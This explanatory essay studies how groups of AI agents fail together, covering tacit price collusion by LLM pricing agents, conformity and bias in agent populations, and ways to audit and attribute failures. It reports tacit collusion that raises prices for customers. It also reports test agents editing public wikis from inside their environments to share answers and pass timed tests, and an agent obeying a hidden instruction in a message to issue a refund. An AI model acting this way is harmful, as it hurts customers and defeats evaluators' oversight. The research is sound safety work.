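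In the rewarded case, a program learns by trial and error which prices earn the most. Several studies have found that Q-learning, a common method, can settle on high prices. Fortune describes similar results from simulated financial markets, where AI trading agents fixed prices to make a collective profit. But *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning finds such strategies too slowly to matter to a company. Other methods often fail to find them. Bichler and colleagues paired each of seven learning programs with every program, including itself, in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings were at or near the competitive price, though one program kept prices close to the maximum when paired with itself.

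In the spontaneous case, nobody asks for collusion or trains the agents on the game. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents price similar products for rival firms. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents couldn't message each other. The researchers prompted each agent to seek the highest long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or saying that the rival was an AI.

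The researchers ran two versions of the prompt 21 times each, with 300 rounds per run. Both led to prices above the competitive level, the price at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price in a single round. One version added that lower prices usually increase sales volume. The other repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, and it led to higher prices than the first and profits close to what a monopolist would earn. Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2.

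To find the cause, they then returned to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Across 3,024 trials, this raised prices by an average of 0.039, where each unit cost 1 to make. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by about the same amount. The agents' written reasons therefore had a small effect on what they did. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

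The agents also punished price cuts only mildly. With the prompt that led to higher prices, when one firm cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about 1 cent, then by smaller amounts, for a total of about 2 cents. With the other prompt, the response was even weaker. A threat this small would hardly deter a seller that calculated its profits carefully. The high prices may be due as much to the agents' reluctance to start a price war as to effective punishment.

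A pricing agent that keeps prices high is doing what its owner asked, and the customers bear the harm, whereas a disloyal critic would betray the people who gave it its instructions. The experiments show that language models can reach an arrangement that benefits them both without discussing it, but they do not show that a critic would be disloyal in this way.

### Testing the conditions

Keppo and colleagues changed one feature of such a market at a time, which makes their experiments a partial test of Drexler's conditions. They used a small open model based on DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs per variation, and repeated some tests with GPT-5-mini, using five. A "patient" agent's prompt gave it a discount factor of 0.95, while a "myopic" agent cared only about the current round. The table shows how far the average price was from the competitive price of $1.47:

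| Pair of agents | DeepSeek-based model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% above | 57% above |
| Both myopic | About equal | 29% below |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% above | 36% above |
| Both patient, but one can't see its rival's prices | 7% above | 42% above |
| Language model against Q-learning | 2% to 8% above | Not tested |
| Larger model against a smaller version | 21% above | Not tested |

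The first two rows support Drexler's preference for single decisions, since removing any concern for the future removed the high prices. Limiting what one agent could see also lowered the markup, by 15 percentage points with each model. Diversity had mixed effects. Q-learning didn't respond to the language model's attempts to keep prices steady, so the two never settled on a high price. But a larger and a smaller model reached almost the same price as two identical ones, because the larger model set a high price early and the smaller one learned to follow it.

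The number of sellers seemed to matter a great deal. With five, prices had not settled after 1,000 rounds, and Keppo and colleagues put them only 3% above the competitive level. But they used the two-seller competitive price for every market, and that price falls as sellers are added. Their demand formula gives a lower benchmark for larger groups, and so a larger markup:

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Markup |
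|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

By this measure, four sellers kept prices as far above the competitive level as two did, although they took nearly three times as long to settle. Three sellers reached the price that a monopolist owning all three firms would have chosen. With more sellers, high prices took longer to emerge and were less stable, but they still occurred with five. A designer who relies only on the number of critics to prevent collusion may need many more than expected.

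Bichler and colleagues found that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. In one set-up, each agent saw its rival's price in each recent round and chose a new price every round. Pairs of these agents kept prices high, even though undercutting by a single step would have won every customer. Pairs moved towards the competitive price in another set-up, where each agent saw only a summary of its own profits and updated its pricing plan every 25 rounds.

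Pairing agents with different set-ups did not always restore competition. When an agent that saw its rival's prices faced one that didn't, the first sometimes set a high price and the second learned to charge slightly less. The first then briefly cut its price to win some sales before raising it again. Prices kept moving, but both agents could still charge more than cost. An inspector who looks only for matching, steady prices would miss this.

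### Deterring and detecting collusion

The simplest deterrent is to tell agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues added such an instruction to the prompts of two patient GPT-5-mini agents, without explaining how to follow it, and the average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04. That was just above the $1 it cost to make each unit, and well below the ordinary competitive price. By the paper's demand formula, each firm would earn only about a tenth of its competitive profit at $1.04, so companies have little reason to use the instruction. Keppo and colleagues add that regulators may be unable to check whether a company uses it.

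The same formula suggests that the original price was also a poor choice for the firms. At $2.31, well above the monopoly price of $1.92, each firm would earn only about 7% more than under competition, while its customers would pay 57% more. Agents that keep prices high together can do serious harm even when they gain little from it.

Asking a model about its intentions is not a reliable check. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it said no, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in their experiments. Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers and concluded, in *Faithful yet Collusive*, that reading an agent's reasoning isn't enough by itself either. An inspector also can't count on finding messages between agents, since the pricing agents didn't need any. When agents do have a way to talk, they may use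 it to collude, as language models did in an experiment by the company Andon Labs that Fish and colleagues cite.

Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit has to cover how a company deploys its agents as well as the prompts and the underlying model. An inspector can learn much of this from the design, including what each agent sees of the others, what it remembers, how often it acts and what it is scored on. These features make the risk of collusion partly visible, but the risk can't be traced to a single agent, because the high prices came from the combination of two agents and the same agent behaved differently with a different partner.

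The bank would have to test a particular pair of agents to find out whether they collude. Drexler suggests rerunning systems from saved points to see what they would have done in other circumstances, which is close to what Fish and colleagues did with their pricing agents. The bank could give its reviewer the same flawed proposal many times, sometimes under the decision agent's name and sometimes under a stranger's. If the reviewer objects only to the stranger's version, it is treating the decision agent as a partner. If it never objects, the cause may be a blind spot rather than collusion, and the bank would need to try a different reviewer to find out.

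## Which failures arise from interaction alone?

The case for dividing a system assumes that each of its risks can be located in a component, an interface or a combination that an inspector can name. Many safety engineers reject this assumption. They argue that testing a valve alone can show how reliable it is but not whether it is safe, because a valve that sticks open may relieve dangerous pressure in one plant and drain the coolant in another. In their view, only the whole plant can be safe or unsafe, and some accidents cannot be traced to any part.

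*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) applies this view to language models. It calls an emergent failure that makes a system less safe, reliable or accountable an "emergent systemic risk". The paper contains no experiments, but other researchers have since measured several effects of this kind.

### Perrow and Leveson

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that operators can't foresee or even see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, events follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can interrupt them.

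Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each fault was small and fairly ordinary. Perrow concluded that safety devices can make matters worse by adding hidden interactions, and that society should give up a few technologies, including nuclear power.

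Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, treats safety as a control problem in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Designers state the constraints a system must never violate, then give people, software and managers the means to enforce them. An accident shows that the controls failed to enforce a constraint, even if every component met its specification. Leveson's examples include the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the legs jolted their sensors as they unfolded, and the software treated the brief signals as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Engineers knew the sensors produced such signals, and the software met its written requirements.

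Perrow and Leveson agree that looking for the broken part often fails to explain an accident, but they disagree about whether people can prevent such accidents. Perrow describes accidents that start with several small failures, which combine in a way nobody could have anticipated. Leveson argues that an accident can happen without any component failing, and she thinks engineers can find the dangerous interactions by studying how each constraint is enforced. She and her colleagues later objected that Perrow considers redundancy almost the only defence, when designers can also remove a hazard or change the controls.

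Leveson's approach suits the bank where someone can state the constraint and predict how the agents will respond to a control. Perrow's pessimism is more convincing where agents exchange free text, because nobody has a good model of how one agent's wording changes another's behaviour. But the bank can still loosen the coupling by freezing every new account for a day, which gives a compliance officer time to stop a bad decision even if nobody understands how the agents reached it.

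### Surprising or unpredictable?

People sometimes call a failure emergent only because it surprised them, as when two agents together overpay a customer even though their spending limits made this predictable. Darius and colleagues use the word more strictly, for behaviour of the whole system that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of the individual components. But an inspector who has the design also knows how the components are connected, and may be able to predict much more than from the components alone.

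The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a property weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's parts and their connections, but only by simulating the system step by step. A property would be strongly emergent if even a perfect simulation of the parts and connections could not produce it. Groups of language models have so far given no clear example of strong emergence.

The difference matters for safety because an inspector can simulate the system to discover a weakly emergent failure before it happens. No analysis of the design could reveal a strongly emergent failure, so the bank would have to wait for it to appear.

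### Two safe parts in a dangerous loop

Suppose the bank's intake and research agents each keep a suspicion score for a customer, and each can read the other's score in a shared record. At every review, each agent halves its own score and adds 0.6 times the other's. If the scores are *x* and *y*, then

next *x* = 0.5*x* + 0.6*y*

next *y* = 0.5*y* + 0.6*x*.

If both scores start at 10, they grow by 10% at each review and reach about 26 after ten reviews, although the customer has done nothing new. If each agent adds only 0.4 times the other's score, both scores fall by 10% at each review and are about 3.5 after ten.

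Testing either agent alone would reveal nothing wrong, since its score would halve every time. The problem is in the loop, which control engineers can check simply by multiplying the gains of its parts. A part's gain is how much it magnifies a steady input. If the research score stays at 1, the intake score settles where *x* = 0.5*x* + 0.6, so *x* = 1.2 and the gain is 1.2. The research agent has the same gain, so a disturbance that travels around the loop is multiplied by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The small-gain theorem guarantees that disturbances die away if each part is stable alone and this product is below 1.

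| Intake agent adds | Research agent adds | Product of gains | Long-run change per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 of the other's score | 0.6 | 1.44 | Grows 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.96 | Shrinks 1% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.64 | Shrinks 10% |

The intake agent is the same in the first two rows, but it is dangerous with one partner and safe with the other. The danger therefore depends on the strength of the whole loop, not on either agent alone.

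The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. If one agent subtracted 0.6 of the other's score instead of adding it, the gains would be just as large, but the scores would die away because each rise would lead to a correction. When both agents add, as in the table, the scores grow whenever the product is above 1.

This example supports the engineers who say that safety is a property of the whole system, but it also shows that a system-level failure can be traced to a specific part. The risk is explicit, because anyone who knows the four numbers can calculate it in advance. The bank can also trace it to the loop and fix it by weakening either link. This is harder with language models because nobody writes these numbers into the design, so researchers have to measure how strongly agents respond to each other.

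### Neutral agents, biased groups

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024). It used the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters match and losing 50 if they don't. The game then repeats with another random pair. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions. The prompt described a game with one partner and did not mention a wider group.

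Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters came to agree on a single letter with all four models tested. With three of the models, this took about 15 rounds, with each agent interacting about once or twice per round. No agent had an incentive to make the whole group agree.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when single agents had no measurable preference. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M and recorded what Llama 3.1 did with each possible memory:

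| Interaction | Share choosing M |
|---|---|
| First, with no memory | 50.8% |
| Second | 48.7% |
| Third | 56.3% |

The first two shares are statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The preference appears in the third because the model responds differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that played M against Q, and then Q against M, next chose M 84.8% of the time. With every letter swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. As M became more common, agents met it in more successful interactions and so chose it more often, which amplified the small initial asymmetry.

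The agents looked neutral because the usual test examined them only with an empty memory. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured each model's choices for every possible memory and then simulated the random pairing. The simulations closely matched groups of real language models. The collective bias is therefore weakly emergent, because it follows from the agents' responses and the rule that pairs them.

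They also found that interaction can reverse a preference. When Llama agents chose between the words "straight" and "gay", single agents leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", the four models had almost the same individual tendencies, yet groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two. An inspector who ranked the models by individual bias would therefore have learned little about how the groups would behave.

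### Did the models already know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) criticised the original experiment on two grounds. They argued that agreement was nearly automatic, because the simulation narrowed an agent's options to the last word that had matched. They also suspected that the models had read about such games in training and were reproducing known results. When they described the game to 14 models, most recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice was the best move, but fewer predicted how the game would end.

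*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original researchers Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, argues that the rule about matches treats all letters alike, so it can't explain why one wins more often. It also reports that the models treated the game as one against a single partner. If each pair had kept its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed.

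The criticism weakens the claim that these groups invent conventions as human societies do, since training may well have taught the models to match a partner. It matters less for safety, because a company that deploys such a group gets a bias that its tests of individual agents missed, whether the agents learned to coordinate in training or through interaction.

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) later tested whether agreement depends on all agents being able to meet. The experiment placed 16 agents in eight different networks where each agent had three neighbours, and ran 432 games with ten letters. Single agents again had no clear preference in 2,000 first choices. In networks with tight local clusters, several competing letters tended to survive. A longer memory made these networks settle faster, but into lasting disagreement. It made more open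 networks settle more slowly. The best memory length for one network may therefore be a poor choice for another.

### When a group holds an opinion its members disfavour

Conformity can keep a group in a position that its members would not choose on their own. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They repeatedly picked one agent from a group of agents without memory, showed it every other agent's opinion, and asked which opinion it wanted to support.

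If *m* is the share holding opinion A minus the share holding opinion B, the probability that an agent chooses A is close to

½(1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]).

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1, *h* is the agent's own bias towards A, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. For an unbiased agent facing a small majority *m*, the average choice is about β*m*. Majorities therefore tend to shrink if β is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, so β plays the same role as the loop strength in the bank example.

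When β is above 1, a group can stay on the side its members disfavour as long as their bias is weaker than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) arctanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, this limit is about 0.27. Suppose *h* is 0.2. An agent that sees an even split chooses its preferred opinion, A, about 69% of the time. But a group that starts with a large majority for B can stay that way, with about 94% of agents supporting B. With *h* = 0.3, the bias is strong enough to move the group to A.

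De Marzo and colleagues tested the formula by starting groups with about 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. It correctly predicted for which opinion pairs the groups would stay there and for which they would switch back to the favoured side. By this measure, groups could get stuck on the disfavoured side for more than 60% of the pairs with one version of Gemma, about 60% with Gemini, and about 30% with ChatGPT.

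A temporary disturbance can also have a lasting effect on a group. On one political question, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50, then removed them. The group kept the removed agents' opinion. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. Flint Ashery and colleagues had found similar differences in the naming game, where the share of stubborn agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

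De Marzo and colleagues call these outcomes misalignment, which is a strong word when some of the opinion pairs are as harmless as tea and coffee. The prompts gave agents no basis for choosing except the opinions of others, so following the majority may have been reasonable. A bank agent that can read the customer's documents might conform less. Still, a panel of reviewers that can see each other's votes has the same kind of feedback loop, which is another reason for the bank to collect their first answers separately.

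### Copying on a public wiki

These experiments took place in settings that researchers designed. In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their test environments. Without being asked to cooperate, they used the pages to share questions and answers. The agents remembered nothing between runs, but the pages persisted and helped later agents pass timed tests.

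De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed 5,929 of the edits, made under 1,201 usernames. They knew what each agent could have seen before it wrote, and found that the agents mostly copied. For example, if a page accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits, the next agent chose it about a fifth of the time. When the page and the latest edits elsewhere favoured different wording, agents followed the page in 72% of cases.

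Simple simulations of this copying reproduced much of the group's behaviour. In one, each newcomer created a page 26% of the time and otherwise picked a page at random from the last 100 edits. This simulation predicted that 2.8% of pages would attract at least 20 agents, and the real figure was 3.1%. A similar simulation of usernames predicted 252 distinct name parts, compared with 256 in the record.

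Most of the collective patterns in the wiki pages follow from one rule and a list of what each agent could see. But the simulations start with agents that already write on the wiki, so they don't explain why the agents began helping each other. An inspector reading the test design would have missed the whole episode unless the design listed the wikis as a channel.

### Information that only the group holds

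A group may also coordinate without its members agreeing on anything. Researchers detect this by measuring synergy, the information that several components provide together but none provides alone. Suppose two agents each report heads or tails at random, and an alarm sounds if the reports match. One report alone gives no information about whether the alarm sounds, but the two together determine it. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the system's task.

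In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent chose a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total was 20 too high and every agent lowered its number by 4, the new total would be 20 too low, and the group could alternate between too high and too low forever, so the agents had to respond differently from each other to succeed.

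One of Riedl's measures is

*S* = *I*(group now; group next) − the sum of *I*(agent now; group next) over all agents.

*I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The group's state is its error, the distance between the total and the target. In the alarm example, if the alarm keeps its state for another round, *S* = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If each agent reported the alarm's state correctly, *S* = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because the formula counts the shared information twice. A positive score therefore indicates synergy, but a negative score doesn't rule it out.

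Short records can produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compared the real groups with shuffled versions of their data. One kind of shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted the agents' records in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others. Riedl also corrected for trends over time. There were 200 groups for each of three prompts:

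| Prompt | Synergy in the group (p-value) | Did sets of three agents predict the next error? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Yes (less than 0.001) | No |
| Rules and a personality for each agent | Yes (less than 0.001) | No |
| The same, plus an instruction to consider what others might do | Yes (0.02) | Yes |

The evidence comes from pooling many groups. In the comparison with shuffled data, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Under the last prompt, a third agent added almost no information beyond what the best pair provided, so the coordination seems to have worked mainly through pairs.

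The three prompts led to similar success rates, and synergy alone did not predict success. Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, meaning information that several agents share. Riedl suggests that a group needs different roles as well as a common goal. Four other models gave broadly similar results, except for a small version of Llama that mostly failed to coordinate. All the results come from one game.

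The measure doesn't show whether coordination is harmful, and it can miss harmful interaction. In a group stuck on a disfavoured opinion, for example, any one agent's view reveals the majority's, so the group would probably have little synergy. The bank would also need to measure outcomes. With six or more components, fully breaking down which ones hold what information becomes impractical, according to Riedl and Rosas, so researchers usually examine pairs or calculate a summary score.

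### What can tests of the whole system find?

A test of the assembled system can reveal a failure nobody predicted, if someone measures the right outcome. The bank could run thousands of simulated customers through all its agents and count the hidden owners who get accounts and the honest businesses that are turned away. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and then moving to real use that gradually exposes more people. Bisconti and colleagues suggest measuring how long an error takes to reach half the agents, and how far the group's behaviour moves from its original goal.

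They also warn of semantic drift, where agents paraphrase each other and gradually come to mean different things by the same term. At the bank, "verified owner" might at first mean someone whose documents an agent has checked, and later mean someone whose name appears in an earlier summary. A test with ten customers may not reveal the change.

Such a problem can develop slowly, as the suspicion scores show. If each agent adds 0.51 times the other's score, equal scores grow by only 1% per review. After 20 reviews they have risen by 22%, which might look like noise, but after 232 they have increased tenfold. A stronger loop can also look harmless at first. Suppose both links are 0.6, the intake score starts at 10 and the research score starts at 0. The intake score falls to 5 at the first review and doesn't exceed 10 until the eighth, so a test that tracked only this score for seven reviews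 would show an improvement over the starting value.

A test's starting point can matter as much as its length. On the political question where stubborn agents had a lasting effect, groups that started evenly split always settled on the opinion the model was biased toward. Groups in which 90% of agents started with the opposite opinion nearly always kept it. A tester who used only even splits would have missed the second result. The bank should therefore also start some tests with a false belief already in the shared record and check whether the agents correct it.

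A bias can also be hard to detect in small groups. In Flint and colleagues' simulations, chance strongly influenced small groups, while large groups settled on the same word every time or, in a few cases, failed to agree. For one pair of words, GPT-4o groups chose the favoured word in 62.6% of runs at the smallest size shown and in all runs at the largest. A tester would need about 120 small-group runs to have a good chance of distinguishing 62.6% from an even split. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words, so no single group size is enough for every test.

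Simulations based on measured responses can make large tests practical. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent has only 1,365 possible memories, so researchers can record the model's response to each one and then simulate thousands of agents without running the model again. With ten words, there are about ten billion possible memories. Agents that write free text have too many to list, so the bank would have to test a sample and keep measuring the same outcomes once the system is in use.

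## After a failure, can the part that caused it be found?

If a design ties each risk to a component, an interface or a combination, an investigator should be able to trace a failure back to the part that caused it. On the best-known benchmark, the strongest models of 2026 named the right agent in about two-thirds to four-fifths of failed runs, but found the exact step in only a third to a half. Some failures have no faulty part to find, such as the one in which two suspicion scores fed each other.

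### Four meanings of "responsible"

In the case of the lost 26% stake, at least four parties could be called responsible:

| Question | Party |
|---|---|
| Where did the fault begin? | The intake agent, which left the stake out of its summary |
| What acted on it? | The decision agent, which opened the account |
| What could have stopped it? | The checking program, which could block the account but had no rule about ownership |
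| Who answers for it in law? | The bank, since nobody can sue or fine an agent |

An engineer would start with the intake agent or the checking program, while a regulator would write to the bank. The decision agent is the easiest to find in the log and probably the least useful to change. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, decides to obey in one step, and issues the refund in the next. Blaming the refund call misses the earlier decision.

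Researchers who label failed runs have to choose one of these meanings. Most look for the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run, which at the bank is the intake summary. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. If a later component was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, they blame that component, because the run could still have recovered until then. If the bank had told its checking program to reject any summary whose percentages don't add up to 100, and the program let this one through, they would blame the program, though most researchers would still blame the intake agent.

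### Replacing one step and running again

The most direct test of a suspected cause is the corrected rerun that Hyland and colleagues describe. A careful version takes four steps:

1. Restore the system to its state just before the suspected step.
2. Replace that step with a corrected one.
3. Let the agents continue, and record whether the run still fails.
4. Do this several times, and compare the results with reruns that keep the original step.

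The comparison in the last step is necessary because an agent may succeed on a second attempt even if nobody corrects anything. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) therefore scores a correction by the success rate after it minus the success rate after the original action. In one case, an agent handling a late delivery sent the customer an incomplete email. Seven models proposed a new email that led to success in five of five reruns, compared with one of five for the original, an effect of 80 percentage points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, which reduced successes from three in five to none.

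Five reruns are too few to judge a single case if the agent often recovers on its own. Suppose a run succeeds half the time whatever the bank changes. With five reruns with the correction and five without, a useless correction will appear to raise the success rate by at least 40 percentage points about one time in six. Canale and Soulis reduced this problem by keeping only failures from which the agent recovered in at most 20% of reruns, and by averaging over 62 of them.

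Redoing a step without correcting it can also mislead, because every later step runs again too. Suppose a failed run has three steps, and only the second affects the outcome, going wrong half the time. Redoing the first step also redoes the second, so the failure rate drops from 100% to 50%, and the first step looks like a cause. Redoing the second has the same effect, while redoing the third has none. Shah chooses the latest step at which redoing still makes a difference, which correctly identifies the second step here. But this is the last point at which the run could be saved, while most benchmarks use the earliest. If the bank's research agent sometimes checks the company register unprompted, Shah's rule may select the research agent even though the fault began at intake.

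### When two errors share the blame

Suppose the stake appears both in the customer's documents and in the company register. The intake agent omits it from the summary, and the research agent fails to search the register. Correcting either error would have revealed the holding company.

Now suppose that the register doesn't list the stake, and the research agent wrongly investigates only owners above 30%. Either failed check alone would have left the stake uninvestigated. The research agent would have ignored a 26% stake even if the summary had been correct, and it wouldn't have seen the stake even if it had used the correct threshold.

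| Errors corrected | Stake in documents and register | Stake omitted and threshold wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Account opens | Account opens |
| Intake error only | Account stopped | Account opens |
| Research error only | Account stopped | Account opens |
| Both | Account stopped | Account stopped |

If an investigator changes one step at a time, both agents look fully responsible in the register case, and naming only one is arbitrary. In the threshold case, neither agent looks responsible.

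Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the errors one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each contributes. In the register case, the failure occurs only when the second error is added. Each agent's error comes second in half the orders, so each agent gets a share of 0.5. In the threshold case, the first error causes the failure and the second adds nothing, which again gives 0.5 each. The shares are fair, but they don't show the bank that one repair would have been enough in the register case, while the threshold case needed both.

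A measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) does separate the two. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that party's choice would decide the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates this with elections. After a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority has a responsibility of 1. After an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch first, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. At the bank, each agent has a responsibility of 1 in the register case and 1/2 in the threshold case.

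Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the responsibility a party should have expected given what it knew. The decision agent's approval was necessary for the account to open, so its responsibility is 1. But if only one in a thousand clean reports conceals such an owner, its blame is about 0.001.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) builds these ideas into a system for auditing groups of agents and robots. It tests separately whether a party had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. It can also count an omission as a cause, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt. On simulated incidents modelled on public records of robot accidents, Audita assigned responsibility exactly as it had been built into the simulations. On genuine accidents it assigned responsibility to nobody, while language-model judges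 always named someone. These incidents had a known causal structure, which free text between bank agents lacks. In a separate test on groups of language models solving mathematics problems, Audita's error was about a third of the judges'.

### How well do models find the cause?

Rerunning every step is slow, so many researchers ask a language model to read the record and name the cause. The 2025 benchmark Who&When made this a standard test. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to Du and Chen, the best of the original methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

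Scores on failure attribution rose considerably in 2026. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked newer models directly for the cause. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, used the older GPT-4o with a method called EMFA. EMFA traces how information passed between steps, picks up to four possible causes and asks the model which correction would have prevented the failure, without rerunning anything.

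| Method | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |

The differences between the three newer models mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of 28 long runs and 63 short ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in finding the step that caused the failure in long runs is a difference of one run.

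Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step, partly because there are fewer agents to choose from. The long runs in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) have an average of 5.7 agents, and some have more than a hundred steps. GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of these runs but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often named the right agent but the wrong step. An agent's name is enough for the bank to decide which team should investigate. That team still has to find out whether the agent misread a document, asked a poor question or wrote a bad summary, because each needs a different repair.

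Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal numbers contain more information about the failing step than their answers do. When prompted directly, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model identified the step in 12.7% of short runs, while a simple formula trained on the model's internal numbers identified it in 47.6%. The formula may have partly learned where in a run the labelled step tends to fall, which would help on this benchmark but not necessarily at the bank.

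Failures seem harder to explain when several agents are involved. *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark, creates failures by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error, so its makers know where each fault began. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tested only on that benchmark's multi-agent runs because models already identify nearly all the causes of failure in the single-agent ones.

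### Can anyone be sure of the right answer?

Some of the models' answers that are marked wrong may be reasonable. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 runs, and they disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to start with a web search blamed an early step, while another accepted their decision to write code and blamed a later one. Several answers sampled from each model covered many of the experts' different views. The paper concludes that benchmarks with one correct answer per failure make models look worse than they are.

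Labels can also make models look better than they are. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that always naming the last step, without reading the run, matched the label 67% to 96% of the time on its data. Most of the failures were omissions, in which a customer-service agent gave up too early, and by convention the label for an omission goes near the end. The paper also looked for a step after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. On those 66, always choosing the last step did little better than chance. The result shows that many failures have no single step that makes the goal unreachable, though the share may differ for teams because the data came from single agents.

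ReplayRCA avoids labels by giving a model credit only if its correction works. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after adjusting for multiple tests. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model found a repair that worked. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about where a run had gone wrong, but ranked eighth at repairing failures. An effective repair may come later in the run than the original fault, so a good score doesn't prove that a model found where the fault began.

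Explaining a failure is also different from preventing it. When models watched the same runs live and could change one action, GPT-6.1 Sol's effect fell from 45.2 to 30.6 points. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference.

### What the bank has to record

An investigator can only work with what the system recorded. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, nobody could reliably find the cause, because the records contain what each agent wrote but not what it had read. On TraceElephant, which includes both, their best method for reading records found the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the method rerun parts of the system helped less than having the fuller records, raising step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

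The bank would need at least these:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
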